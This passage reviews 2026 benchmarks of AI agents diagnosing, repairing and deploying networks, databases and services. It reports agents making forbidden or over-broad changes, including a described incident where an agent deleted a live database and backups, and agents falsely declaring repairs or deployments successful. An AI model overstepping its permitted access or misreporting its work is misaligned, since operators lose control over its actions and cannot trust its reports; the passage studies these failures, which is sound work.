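Faults in a network can be harder to place, because a broken router may first show up as an unreachable website several connections away. Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting*, built NIKA, a set of 640 incidents on simulated networks. It covers 54 kinds of problem, from cut links to wrong routing settings. They tested three models on 150 incidents and asked whether there was a fault, where it was and what had caused it:

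| Model | Detected the fault | Located it | Named the root cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% |

Agents detected faults about as accurately when the networks grew from an average of 11 devices to 101, but they got worse at locating the faults and naming their causes. A larger network has more places where a fault could produce the same symptom.

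Less than 1 percent of GPT-5's tool calls produced an error, so calling the tools correctly was not the difficulty. GPT-5 did worst when devices or links were overloaded or corrupting data. The telemetry showed damaged packets and overflowing queues, but the agent tended to give a vague answer such as "link unstable" without explaining why.

Every incident in NIKA contains a real fault, so an agent that always reported a fault would score 100 percent on detection.

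### Reports of faults that don't exist

*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the network is healthy. Its 200 help-desk tickets cover eight simulated networks. Eighty describe a real fault accurately, 24 name the wrong device, 24 give the wrong cause and 72 report a fault that doesn't exist. Two of the three agents tested, plain Claude Code and SADE, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. SADE adds written procedures for different families of fault. The third agent was GPT-5 in a simple harness.

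A language model graded each diagnosis from 0 to 1. The agents averaged 0.93 when the ticket was accurate, 0.96 when it named the wrong device and 0.91 when it gave the wrong cause. A real fault leaves traces, and the agents found them even when the ticket was wrong. Their average fell to 0.82 on healthy networks.

The wording of the false tickets made a big difference. The researchers rewrote each one in several styles without changing the network. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent reported a fault on a healthy network:

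| Style of false ticket | SADE | Claude Code | Simple harness, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 24% | 11% | 16% |
| Non-technical, certain of the cause | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| Non-technical, unsure of the cause | 28% | 51% | 32% |
| The same, without names or addresses | 34% | 74% | 45% |

Claude Code did best with users who were confident but mistaken and worst with vague ones, and in the last row it ran out of turns in 49 percent of its attempts. If a ticket wrongly says that a particular router port is failing, the agent can test the port and find that it works, but a complaint that the internet "keeps hiccuping" gives it nothing definite to rule out.

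The agents usually established that the reported symptom wasn't there, but then kept looking until they found some harmless oddity and called it the cause. SADE's procedures may have given it more oddities to choose from. They brought no visible benefit on real faults, where SADE scored 0.91 with accurate tickets and plain Claude Code scored 0.94.

Models can also invent a cause when they have too little evidence. In *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), models worked from written incident reports and often gave a plausible cause that the report didn't support. In one case, a model correctly identified failed file uploads but attributed them to a generic problem with a "backend service, API, or database". The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. Such answers can still gain points on automatic metrics based on shared wording, because they describe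 the symptom in the same words as the correct answer.

### Missing evidence or wrong conclusions

For the stronger models tested, drawing the right conclusion now appears to be at least as big a problem as finding the evidence. The clearest comparison comes from Bi and colleagues, who gave models the same cases in two ways. In one, a program selected the evidence and the model answered in a single response. In the other, the model investigated freely in Codex. The table gives the share of cases in which the first answer was right:

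| Model | Evidence selected for it | Free to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.4% | 68.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.4% | 87.0% |

Given identical evidence, the stronger model did 14 points better, which must come from how it interpreted that evidence. When the models were free to investigate, Luna gained 9 points and Sol gained 13. That gain reflects more than finding extra evidence, because in Codex the models can also write programs to analyse the data.

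In the runs that Bi and colleagues compared, Sol was nearly 18 points more accurate than Luna, though it looked at the component that caused the fault in only two to five more cases out of a hundred. Sol's advantage didn't come from searching more widely, since in Codex it queried 12 percent of the system's components and Luna queried 16 percent. When Bi and colleagues instead gave a model more reasoning effort, it queried more components, but its accuracy rose by only 2 to 4 points.

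A better harness can help an agent collect all the required evidence more often, but the agent may still misdiagnose the fault. Wang, Yu and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in a simple harness and in Codex, allowing up to 50 tool calls in each. On the ticket site, Codex raised the share of cases with complete evidence from 38 to 81 percent, but the share with the right diagnosis rose only from 55 to 67 percent. So in at least 14 percent of cases, the agent in Codex had all the required evidence and still gave the wrong diagnosis.

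Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, looked at how investigations go wrong. They collected 5,000 runs on failures of the same ticket site. With one general-purpose harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right service in 90.0 percent of 500 cases and Qwen3.5-Plus in 79.2 percent. Two researchers then classified all 154 wrong diagnoses, and many had more than one flaw. These are the numbers of runs with some of the main flaws, worked out from the published percentages:

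| Flaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (50 failures) | Qwen3.5-Plus (104 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't check a named component's resources or restarts | 17 | 66 |
| Didn't compare with a healthy period | 13 | 54 |
| Took the loudest symptom for the cause | 21 | 34 |
| Confused the two sides of a call between services | 43 | 64 |
| Named a state outside the permitted list | 41 | 21 |

The stronger model skipped far fewer checks than the weaker one. It also misread evidence less often, but this improvement was smaller, so misreading was the main remaining failure. The stronger model named states outside the permitted list more often than the weaker one. Lu and colleagues treat these as fabricated causes, though some may have been reasonable ideas that didn't fit the list.

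These results give some support to the view that agents act on habit. Qwen's next query followed up relevant evidence from the previous result in only 24.9 percent of steps, compared with 54.3 percent for Claude. A stronger model therefore seems to act on habit considerably less, even without special training.

Lu and colleagues also built an add-on that shows the agent what data is available before it starts and makes it check its reasoning before it answers. The add-on raised accuracy by between 3.5 and 35.1 points in all fourteen combinations of model, harness and benchmark they tried. On one benchmark, the agent gave up on a source of evidence after an error or an empty result in 4.7 percent of runs, down from 15.1 percent. It confused the two sides of a call in 13.6 percent of runs, up from 11.8 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

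## Whether agents can complete a repair that lasts

After identifying the cause of a fault, an agent still has to choose a fix, apply it without breaking anything else and confirm that the system has recovered. Agents now do this fairly well when there is only one fault and the test ends as soon as the system looks healthy. They do much worse when faults overlap, when a verifier restarts the repaired service, or when the agent may change only a few settings.

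### One fault at a time

SREGym has 90 problems on live Kubernetes clusters. Each is a separate incident, usually with a single fault. The agent submits a written diagnosis, then repairs the system and submits again. A language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions, and its grades matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 diagnoses. A program grades the repair by checking that the fault is gone and that the system is healthy again.

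Clark and colleagues ran four combinations of harness and model three times on each problem. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the best diagnosis rate, at 72.6 percent. The same model had the best repair rate, 78.5 percent, when run in Stratus, a harness designed for site reliability work. Clark and colleagues attribute the higher repair rate to Stratus's ability to undo a change that didn't help and try another. Stratus made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one.

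They then repeated the runs with harmless background disturbances, such as an unrelated pod restarting. Two disturbances began every five minutes, and each lasted two minutes. Claude Code's diagnosis rate fell to 62.6 percent, though its repair rate stayed at about 76 percent. The repair rate of Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5 to 61.1 percent. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault. In several cases they found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it had nothing to do with the disturbance they were investigating.

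Some of the newer problems have two causes that sustain each other. For example, in a hotel-booking application, a service gives up on a call after 50 milliseconds and can retry it up to 30 times. This works at 3,000 requests per second until a short burst of processor load delays the calls. The calls time out, the services retry them all at once, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the burst ends. No agent identified both causes in problems of this type.

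### Sixty faults in an hour

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a running application where faults overlap, as they often do for on-call engineers. Each run injects about sixty faults over an hour, with the rate rising fourfold, and then adds no new faults for half an hour. About six faults are active at once on average, and up to eleven at the peak.

Nobody tells the agent that a fault has occurred. Every two minutes, a program starts the agent, gives it all the alerts so far and the notes it has saved, and allows it 110 seconds to work. A fault stays active for four to twelve minutes, and then the test program removes it.

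The score gives each fault three yes-or-no marks:

- *a* is 1 if the agent reported an incident that matches the fault and contains at least one of its alerts.
- *b* is 1 if the agent named exactly the right service and the right faulty item, such as a setting or a software image.
- *c* is 1 if the agent's own action cured the fault before the test program removed it, and the symptom stayed away.

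A further mark, *d*, is 1 if the agent ever attempted a forbidden operation, such as reading a protected secret. The score for a run is:

score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × average over all faults of (a + ab + abc) ÷ 3

Suppose a run has three faults. The first is a wrong password on the cache. The agent groups the alerts, names the password setting and corrects it in time, so this fault scores (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 1. The second is a bad software image in the payment service. The agent groups the alerts but blames the memory limit, then happens to fix the fault by returning the service to its previous version. Because *a* and *c* are 1 but *b* is 0, this fault scores (1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.33. The third is a slow connection to the shipping service, which the agent never reports, so it scores 0. The average is 0.44 and the run's score is 44.4, or 22.2 if the agent also tried a forbidden operation.

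An agent that grouped and located every fault but repaired none would score 66.7, so a middling score can hide a complete failure to repair anything. Tian and colleagues tested ten methods, nine of them with two inexpensive models each, and that is close to what happened. The table shows five of the results, averaged over three applications:

| Method | Model | Grouped | Located | Repaired | Score |
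|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | none | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 14.3 |

Keep-agent with the Kimi model scored highest, at 41.3. Keep-agent groups alerts by fixed rules and calls the model once every two minutes for diagnoses and repairs. Runbook came second without using a model. It looks up each alert in a table and carries out the listed action, such as a restart. No method repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults in time.

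When the agents acted, they usually acted on the right service. ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, made 46 changes when run with Kimi, and 44 of them were on services with a live fault that nobody repaired. In one run, Claude Code found the service with a bad software image but first tried two useless configuration changes and then a patch that the safety rules rejected. It then returned the service to the previous version, which was the right remedy, but the test program removed the fault two minutes later, before the service could recover. Keep-agent made the same repair on another application within about three minutes and got full credit.

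The time limit therefore explains part of the result. For the methods that repaired anything, the median repair took 7 to 13 minutes, about as long as many of the faults lasted. A real fault doesn't disappear after twelve minutes, so an agent that needs fifteen to repair it could still be useful.

In gentler runs, Tian and colleagues injected five or ten faults and left them in place until the end. ReAct did far better:

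| Faults per run | Grouped | Located | Repaired | All three | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 38.9 |
| 10 | 72.8% | 28.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% | 34.8 |
| About 60 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 25.4 |

The score fell by about a third while the repair rate fell from half to almost zero. Overload probably accounts for much of the decline, but the runs also differed in how long faults lasted and how often the agent could act, so it's impossible to say how much.

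Other limits make the results hard to apply to the best agents. The two models are far from the strongest available, and Tian and colleagues disabled the command line in Codex and Claude Code, although those harnesses work best with it. Scores also depend on which faults are drawn for a run. On one application, ReAct scored 20.1, 7.3 and 17.0 with three different fault schedules.

Tian and colleagues also compared the harm to users with the harm when no agent was present. RAG, another method that makes one model call at a time, left users with 50 percent more failed or slow requests than no agent did when it ran on Kimi. An agent called ORBIT never changed anything, yet harm was 7 percent lower than with no agent when it ran on one model and 1 percent lower when it ran on the other. Those differences can only be chance. OpsMem made only five changes in three runs with Kimi, and harm was 24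 percent higher than with no agent, so chance may account for quite large differences too.

### Recovery under traffic and after a restart

Fu and colleagues returned to testing separate incidents, but with a much stricter verifier. Their benchmark, Incident-Arena, has 20 tasks on an online shop, a business-management system and a chat service modelled on Slack. Ten models attempted every task three times at each available reasoning setting, for 3,000 runs. The agent has an hour, and then a program applies two checks.

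1. The outcome check measures whether the service works. Customers' simulated traffic continues for three minutes after the agent has stopped, while the program measures how many requests succeed and how long they take. The limits come from measurements of the healthy system.

2. The safety check tests whether the new setting survives a restart or a repeat of the fault, and whether the agent kept within its remit and left protected data intact.

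If a queue of background jobs has filled up, deleting the jobs would empty it and might bring the service back to normal. That repair could pass the first check, but it would fail the second because the company would have lost the jobs. Fu and colleagues also confirmed for every task that a scripted correct repair passes both checks and that doing nothing fails.

Agents passed the outcome check in 2,129 of the 3,000 runs (71 percent) but passed both checks in only 1,139 (38 percent). A company that judged these agents by its dashboards alone would therefore think they were almost twice as reliable as they are. On one chat-service task, all 150 runs got the service working again, but 135 of them failed on safety.

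The best configuration was GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting. Fu and colleagues put its pass rate at 64.3 percent in their abstract and 65 percent in their conclusion, but their task-by-task results show 36 passes in 60 runs, or 60.0 percent. Averaged over all settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59 percent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54 percent. The two agents often failed on different tasks. On a chat-service task with three planted faults, Astra passed none of its 15 runs and Opus passed 13. On another task, Astra passed 14 and Opus passed 4. A company may therefore learn very little from an average about which agent will handle its own incidents.

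Agents often found the repair easily, taking the first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. The full reference repair appeared in 55 percent of runs, but only 59 percent of those runs passed.

Of the 672 runs that failed despite the full repair, 340 failed only the outcome check. In some, a restart was still in progress or a queue was still emptying when the agent declared the job finished. More often, the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that removing the fault didn't undo. Most of these services didn't recover during the three minutes of measurement, so the agent needed to notice the damage and clean it up, not just wait a little longer.

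Another 329 runs failed the safety check. The most common mistake, in 145 runs, was to move a scheduled maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. In 38 runs, the agent repaired a pool of database connections but then raised it above its permitted maximum.

Fu and colleagues checked each failure, including those without the full repair, against several rules in order and classified it by the first one it met. The numbers in the middle column are calculated from the published percentages. The last column counts every failure that fits the description, so one run can appear there several times.

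| What went wrong | Main reason | Applies at all |
|---|---|---|
| The repair didn't last | 517 | 782 |
| Declared finished too early | 466 | 756 |
| Changed something not permitted | 427 | 448 |
| Never declared finished | 317 | 317 |
| Left the fault or its damage in place | 170 | 809 |
| Another check failed | 51 | – |

These add up to 1,948 failures, but the published pass rates imply 1,861, so the exact counts may be off. A discrepancy of that size would not change the general pattern. No single reason dominates, and the reasons differ by model. GPT-6 Astra ran out of time or steps in 32 percent of its failures, while Claude Fable 5.1 did so in only 5 percent but made forbidden changes in 25 percent.

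For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the average pass rate rose only slightly, from 39.2 percent at the lowest setting to 43.8 percent at the highest. The plausible range for this change runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 13.8, so more reasoning may not have helped at all. The average cost of a run rose from $1.46 to $3.38, which works out to about $3.70 per successful repair at the lowest setting and $7.70 at the highest.

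### The right cause and the wrong remedy

Incident-Arena doesn't grade diagnoses, so it can't show how often an agent understood the fault but chose a bad remedy. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. They recorded 302 incidents in a demonstration shop and listed the valid repairs for each. A model received the logs, metrics and other evidence, then named the faulty service, the type of fault, and one action with its target.

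In one incident, the cart service can't look up the network addresses of other services. The valid action is to repair the lookup. Restarting a service, a natural first step, would leave the lookup broken.

The best group of models named the right service in 91.4 to 99.7 percent of incidents but proposed a valid repair in only 36.8 to 60.3 percent. Even when these models got both the service and the type of fault right, 39.5 to 62.0 percent of their repairs were invalid. Qi and colleagues also applied a short lookup table to the correct diagnoses, with fixed rules such as "if memory is short, raise the limit". It produced a valid repair 59.9 percent of the time, about as often as the best model.

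These failure rates are higher than in SREGym, where agents failed to repair 11 to 32 percent of the faults they had diagnosed correctly. One likely reason is that SREGym's agents could watch the system and try again, while Qi and colleagues' models submitted a single plan. If so, agents often succeed at repair by correcting their first attempt, and they would repair fewer faults at a company that let them make only one change.

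Qi and colleagues' grading may also be too strict. A plan counts as valid only if it matches the list, and some plans failed because of their form. The researchers applied one model's plans to a live system, and 146 of the 302 were both on the list and successful. This count excludes any plan that wasn't on the list, even if it would have worked.

The faults themselves are also a problem, because Qi and colleagues created them with Chaos Mesh, a tool that deliberately disrupts a system. Clark and colleagues criticise tests built this way because the only way to remove the cause of the fault is to stop the tool, so they planted real defects in SREGym instead.

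### Changing only what the task permits

An agent asked to fix one thing sometimes changes others, which operators usually assume it will leave alone. In Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues had detailed records for 439 of the failures in which an agent changed something it shouldn't have. In 261 of them, the agent changed a different part of the system from the one with the fault. In 57, it found the right setting but moved it past the permitted limit, and in 51 it changed protected settings of the database server.

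Those agents had broken limits that the task set, but instructions often leave the limits unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied such requests with 69 routine operations, such as deleting an old software branch or restarting a service. Each request was written in 32 versions, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how clearly they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a small test area or a shared live system. The vaguest versions referred to the target with phrases like "the old one" when several objects fitted the description.

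Everything else stayed the same, including the one correct action. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong object or made a broader change than necessary. The agents ran commands without asking for approval each time.

Across five combinations of model and harness, agents overstepped in 27.0 to 46.3 percent of all runs. In many other runs they did nothing, and they overstepped in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted. These averages depend on how many vague requests Ji and colleagues included, and most real requests may be clearer, so the comparison between versions is more informative.

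Of the runs in which an agent acted, 67.9 percent were correct and stayed within bounds when the request named the exact target, compared with 8.6 percent when it described the target most vaguely. Making the action unclear had a smaller effect, lowering the share from 50.9 to 29.4 percent. The danger of a mistake barely changed how often agents acted: they did so in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0 percent when it could spread through a shared system.

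An agent that isn't sure which object the user means can ask. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38 to 45 percent of all runs, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 percent and usually went ahead. The rate also varied with the harness. A small OpenAI model asked in 31.8 percent of runs in Codex but only 10.5 percent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, though they didn't test this separately.

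They tested mostly small models and replaced heavier tools, including the Kubernetes command, with simulated versions. Stronger models may guess less often, but the mistake has happened outside a test. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS in which an agent reportedly working on a test system deleted the company's live database and its backups. Car-rental businesses that relied on PocketOS lost service.

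The simplest precaution is to name the exact object in the request. This works for a planned change, such as deleting a particular branch, but less well for an incident, because the person reporting that checkout has failed usually doesn't know which component needs changing. The operator can still limit which components the agent can change, or require approval for changes to shared systems. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents made over-broad changes in 59.8 percent of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2 percent of runs on infrastructure tasks, far more than in any other category.

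### Agents and human database administrators

Whether a pass rate of 59 percent is poor or excellent depends on how well people do. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a human baseline for database repair. It contains 106 incidents on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, with live traffic and thousands of metrics to search. A repair has to restore the database or remove the fault without breaking safety conditions.

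The human reference passed 99 of the 106 incidents (93.4 percent), while the best of eight automated systems passed 19 (17.9 percent). On average, the automated systems diagnosed 32.7 percent of the incidents. They repaired 19.6 percent, but only 12.4 percent safely, so more than a third of their successful repairs broke a safety condition.

The agents' safe pass rate averaged 19.6 percent on incidents classed as easy and 7.6 percent on hard ones, far below the human result even on easy incidents. Chen and colleagues published these results in July 2026, and the two specialised database agents they tested ran on GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 would probably do better, but they would need five times the best system's score to match the human reference. *DiagDBench* (November 2026), a benchmark with 454 expert-annotated test cases on two database systems, also reports persistent limitations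 in the agents it tested.

The gap for databases may not apply to all operations work. A careless repair can destroy the data in a database, while an agent can often restart a simple web service without losing anything. Experienced administrators also know from past incidents which fixes have side effects, and that knowledge is probably less common in training text than instructions for applying them.

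### How an agent could tell that it has finished

Agents are bad at judging whether they have repaired everything. Twelve Incident-Arena tasks have more than one fault. In 595 runs on these tasks, the agent carried out only part of the reference repair, and in 549 of them it declared the job complete. Only 15 of the 595 passed. An agent that fixes one fault usually sees some improvement, which it can easily mistake for full recovery.

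A single successful test can mislead an agent in the same way. Fu and colleagues altered one task so that a hidden program restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Its records show that in each of these runs it had tried a write to the database, which happened to succeed just before the fault returned. In the other six runs, the agent correctly reported that the fault remained. On the ordinary version of the task, all 17 reports were correct.

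These false reports look like honest mistakes, and a simple change in procedure might prevent many of them. An agent could check its repair roughly as the verifier does, by repeating the test for several minutes under real traffic, then restarting the service and testing it again.

Spending longer on a task doesn't have the same effect. Among runs with the full repair, agents that declared the task finished within two minutes of their last correct action passed 71.7 percent of the time, while those that took ten minutes or more passed 18.6 percent of the time. Agents that made no further changes passed 69.6 percent of the time, and those that did passed 53.0 percent. Fu and colleagues conclude that an agent should check the service under load and otherwise leave a correct repair alone.

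The advice is sensible, but the figures don't prove it. An agent whose repair works at once has no reason to continue, while one that still sees errors will keep looking and may change something else. Fu and colleagues compared runs within the same task to rule out task difficulty as the reason some runs were slow. But two runs on the same task can still go differently, for example because a larger backlog built up in one. A proper test would be to randomly choose half of the agents that had just made the correct repair and tell them to change nothing more.

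The harness could also check the agent's changes. Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026), in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, describe one that saves a component's state before the agent changes it, then monitors the service for some seconds. If the service's health worsens, the harness undoes the change and reports the reason to the agent. After two reversals, it blocks the next attempt until a person has reviewed it. Their grading program can also require a service to stay healthy for a set time before counting a fault as fixed.

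Such a harness would catch a change that does immediate harm, but not a setting that disappears at the next restart or a maintenance job that causes trouble only when it next runs. To catch those, the operator would have to specify in advance which events a repair must survive, and the harness would have to trigger them. Triggering them is easy on a test cluster, but restarting a live database to see whether a repair lasts could cause a second outage.

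Anyone who tries such changes will need many runs to tell whether they work. Odmark and colleagues used their harness to test whether agents repaired faults better when they could read reports of past incidents. Early small samples overstated the effects about threefold. With 60 runs, the average gain was 3.9 points, which could have been chance.

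## Whether agents can build and link deployments from bare machines

Unlike an agent repairing an existing system, an agent deploying a new one has to build it, and each piece depends on the ones before it. Mistakes are harder to notice in deployment than in repair, because a piece can work when the agent installs it and fail only when something else changes.

### Five steps and a hidden mistake

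Suppose a company wants to put a small parts catalogue on the web. It gives an agent an empty Linux machine with a spare disk for the data.

1. The agent prepares the machine. It formats the spare disk and attaches it to a folder called /data. But it doesn't add the disk to the file that Linux reads at startup, so the disk will stay attached only until the next restart. For now, the folder shows the right amount of free space.

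2. It installs a database, tells it to keep its files in /data and creates a table of parts. A test query works.

3. It connects the application by giving it the database's address and password. It adds a part through the application and reads it back.

4. It publishes the catalogue through a proxy, a program that receives requests from the web and passes them to the application. The catalogue opens in a browser on another machine.

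5. It restarts everything and checks. The machine comes up without the disk, so /data is an empty folder.

The result depends on the database's startup script. If the script stops when the database files are missing, the application can't connect and the proxy returns an error page. The agent must then trace that page back to a mistake it made four steps earlier. If the script creates a new database whenever the folder is empty, and the application creates any missing tables, the site appears to work but the parts are gone. The old data is still on the disk, but new entries go into the new database.

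None of the agent's checks in steps 1 to 4 could have caught this, because they tested only what the machine was doing at the time. The easiest useful check would have been to restart the machine after step 1, when there was nothing on it to lose, and see whether the disk came back. In step 5, the agent needs to look for the specific part it added in step 3, because opening the front page would not show that the database was empty.

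Restarting can also expose a timing problem. The database was already running when the agent first started the application, but after a restart both start at about the same time, and the application may exit if the database isn't ready.

A later check can confirm an early mistake if it relies on the same faulty information. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) describes this in a nine-stage investment task for GPT-4.1, a very old model. Every portfolio met the client's rules when each stage received correct inputs, but none of the 33 portfolios did when the model had to use its own earlier output. The first stage had written the rules in a form that the next stage couldn't fully read, so several limits were silently lost. The monitoring stage then checked the portfolios against the shortened list and certified them.

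### Where new deployments fail

One of Ding and colleagues' tasks is much like the parts catalogue. The agent deploys a depot's inventory service, its database and a monitoring program in containers, which are packages that hold a program and what it needs to run. A part added before the database's container is replaced must still be readable afterwards, and a status page must report an error whenever the catalogue is unavailable. At least one of the seven models they tested completed this task, but not all did.

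Their benchmark has 136 tasks, and each model tried each task once. The table follows the 952 runs through the verifier's four stages:

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Failed there | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software builds | 952 | 52 | 5.5% |
| The services start and stay ready | 900 | 110 | 12.2% |
| The system does what it should | 790 | 97 | 12.3% |
| It meets the other requirements, such as no exposed passwords | 693 | 54 | 7.8% |

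Each stage stopped at most an eighth of the runs that reached it, but together the stages stopped a third of all runs. Ding and colleagues also tested whether the verifier would accept a status page that always reported good health. The page passed the readiness stage, but later checks caught it.

The seven models completed 82.0 percent of the repair tasks but only 51.3 percent of the new deployments, and each model did better on repairs. The two groups contain different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But repair tasks also leave much less to build. Submitting the broken systems unchanged earned an average of 42 percent of the available partial credit, compared with less than 1 percent for submitting the starting files for new deployments.

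Human guidance may help agents complete more tasks. A junior engineer directing Claude Code with Sonnet 5 completed 23 of 25 tasks, while the same model working alone completed 18. This is weak evidence because there was only one engineer and Claude Code is a more elaborate harness than the one the model used alone.

### Research code on an empty machine

Containers spare an agent much of the work of preparing a machine. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) prohibited Docker, the most common container software. It gave agents a research paper, its code and a new virtual machine, and they had to install everything directly on the machine within 10 to 60 minutes, depending on the task.

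The 51 tasks come from artificial intelligence, computer systems and scientific computing. Twenty-two need a graphics processor, and the agent must install its drivers. Five require building a custom Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Ten use code from 2011 to 2018 that often no longer works with current compilers and libraries.

After the agent finishes, a hidden verifier runs a short version of an experiment from the paper, such as one round of training. It then searches the logs for crashes, missing software and failed compilation. If it finds none, it checks whether the experiment produced the right kind of output. Wang, Qian and colleagues confirmed that their own setup scripts passed on all 51 tasks.

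They tested five models in the OpenHands harness. The last column counts the failures in which the agent ended the run itself, rather than running out of time or steps:

| Model | Tasks passed | Pass rate | Failures | Agent stopped by choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26 | 51.0% | 25 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 | 47.1% | 27 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 27.5% | 37 | 15 |
| Grok 4.20 | 6 | 11.8% | 45 | 28 |
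| GPT-5.4-Mini | 4 | 7.8% | 47 | 42 |

None of these models is among the strongest now available, so the pass rates probably understate what current agents can do.

Of the 181 failures, 45 were crashes, 32 were missing or incompatible software and five were failed compilations. The other 99 passed the check for common errors but didn't produce what the experiment required, so a verifier that only looked for error messages would have missed more than half of the failures.

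In one of these runs, GPT-5.3-Codex set up code for AdaLoRA, a method of adapting language models. It installed the method's own library, tested it on a toy model and reported success. The paper's experiment fine-tunes a real language model, and doing so requires another library, which the agent had not installed.

Wang, Qian and colleagues think the main problem is that agents judge poorly when to stop. Agents ended 102 of the failed runs themselves, and in 60 of those they reported success. In another 32 they reported partial success, which Wang, Qian and colleagues also count as a mismatch with the verifier. That seems harsh, since an agent that reports partial success is right that the job is unfinished.

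The instructions may explain some of the false reports of success. They called for a simple test and ruled out running the paper's full experiments, so an agent that chose a small test was following them. But it still failed to install software that the paper's code needed, which the instructions also called for. A fairer test of judgment would be to tell the agent that somebody will run a short version of the experiment, then count the false reports that remain.

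Agents read the logs or changed the command after about 53 percent of failed commands in successful runs, compared with 36 percent in failed runs. Otherwise they mostly waited or tried the same thing again. Some of that waiting was for slow commands that had not failed, especially with Gemini, which rarely specified how long the harness should wait.

Building old code can require editing it as well as installing the right packages. SILT, a storage system from 2011, depends on functions that a later version of a library removed. GPT-5.4-Mini replaced some outdated names, couldn't get further and correctly reported partial success. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file that recreated the missing functions, changed eight other files and passed.

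The 19 tasks that every model failed involved an average of 3.5 kinds of problem each, such as missing packages and graphics drivers, compared with 2.6 for the tasks that some models passed. This difference may not show that problems add up along a chain, because Wang, Qian and colleagues counted a problem if it appeared in any failed run. The tasks that every model failed had more chances to show each problem, with five failed runs each compared with an average of fewer than three for the others.

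### Checks after the service works

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses physical machines, virtual machines and containers. Its 12 tasks cover four layers: hardware (one task), the software on a single host (one), systems spread over several hosts (seven) and applications for users (three). In the hardware task, the agent has to restore power to a machine through its separate management connection.

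The benchmark's design has four points at which a verifier can examine the system:

- Immediately after the agent finishes, it checks whether the agent met the objective.
- Under continuing load or repeated probes, it looks for a service that slowly gets worse.
- After a restart, it checks whether settings and data are still there.
- At the end of a system's life or an incident, it checks that nothing unwanted remains.

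Few tasks use all four, and there is no separate pass rate for the checks under load. Gao and colleagues instead sorted the checks by purpose. Across 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each task, agents passed 91.5 percent of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9 percent on whether it would last and 38.9 percent on cleanup. These figures come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show the same systems getting worse over time. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks, and agents passed just 1 of 54 checks on one of them.

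That task is based on a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server's new identity didn't match the one on record. Agents often restored the service but left a marker showing that the incident was still open. The best attempts usually passed 14 of the 15 checks, yet scored only about 0.5, because the benchmark gives each check this weight:

weight = (1 − share of attempts that pass the check) + 0.1

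For example, if 95, 90 and 5 percent of attempts pass a task's three checks, the weights are 0.15, 0.20 and 1.05. An agent that fails only the hardest check scores (0.15 + 0.20) ÷ 1.40 = 0.25, so a low score can mean that the agent forgot one thing that agents nearly always forget.

Most of the 12 tasks involve recovering a damaged system or correcting its settings. Only one is a deployment from scratch, in which the agent sets up Ceph, a system that stores data across many machines. Gao and colleagues plan to include tasks that migrate a running system to a new design, but they haven't run any.

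The Ceph deployment was the hardest task, with an average score of 34 percent. The table compares it with the overall results for the seven highest-scoring combinations:

| Model | Average, all tasks | Perfect attempts, all tasks | Ceph deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.2 | 77.8% | 87 |
| Grok 4.5 | 84.3 | 75.0% | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.1 | 72.2% | 47 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 81.4 | 69.4% | 17 |
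| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.2 | 63.9% | 100 |
| Kimi K3 | 77.3 | 66.7% | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.2 | 63.9% | 74 |

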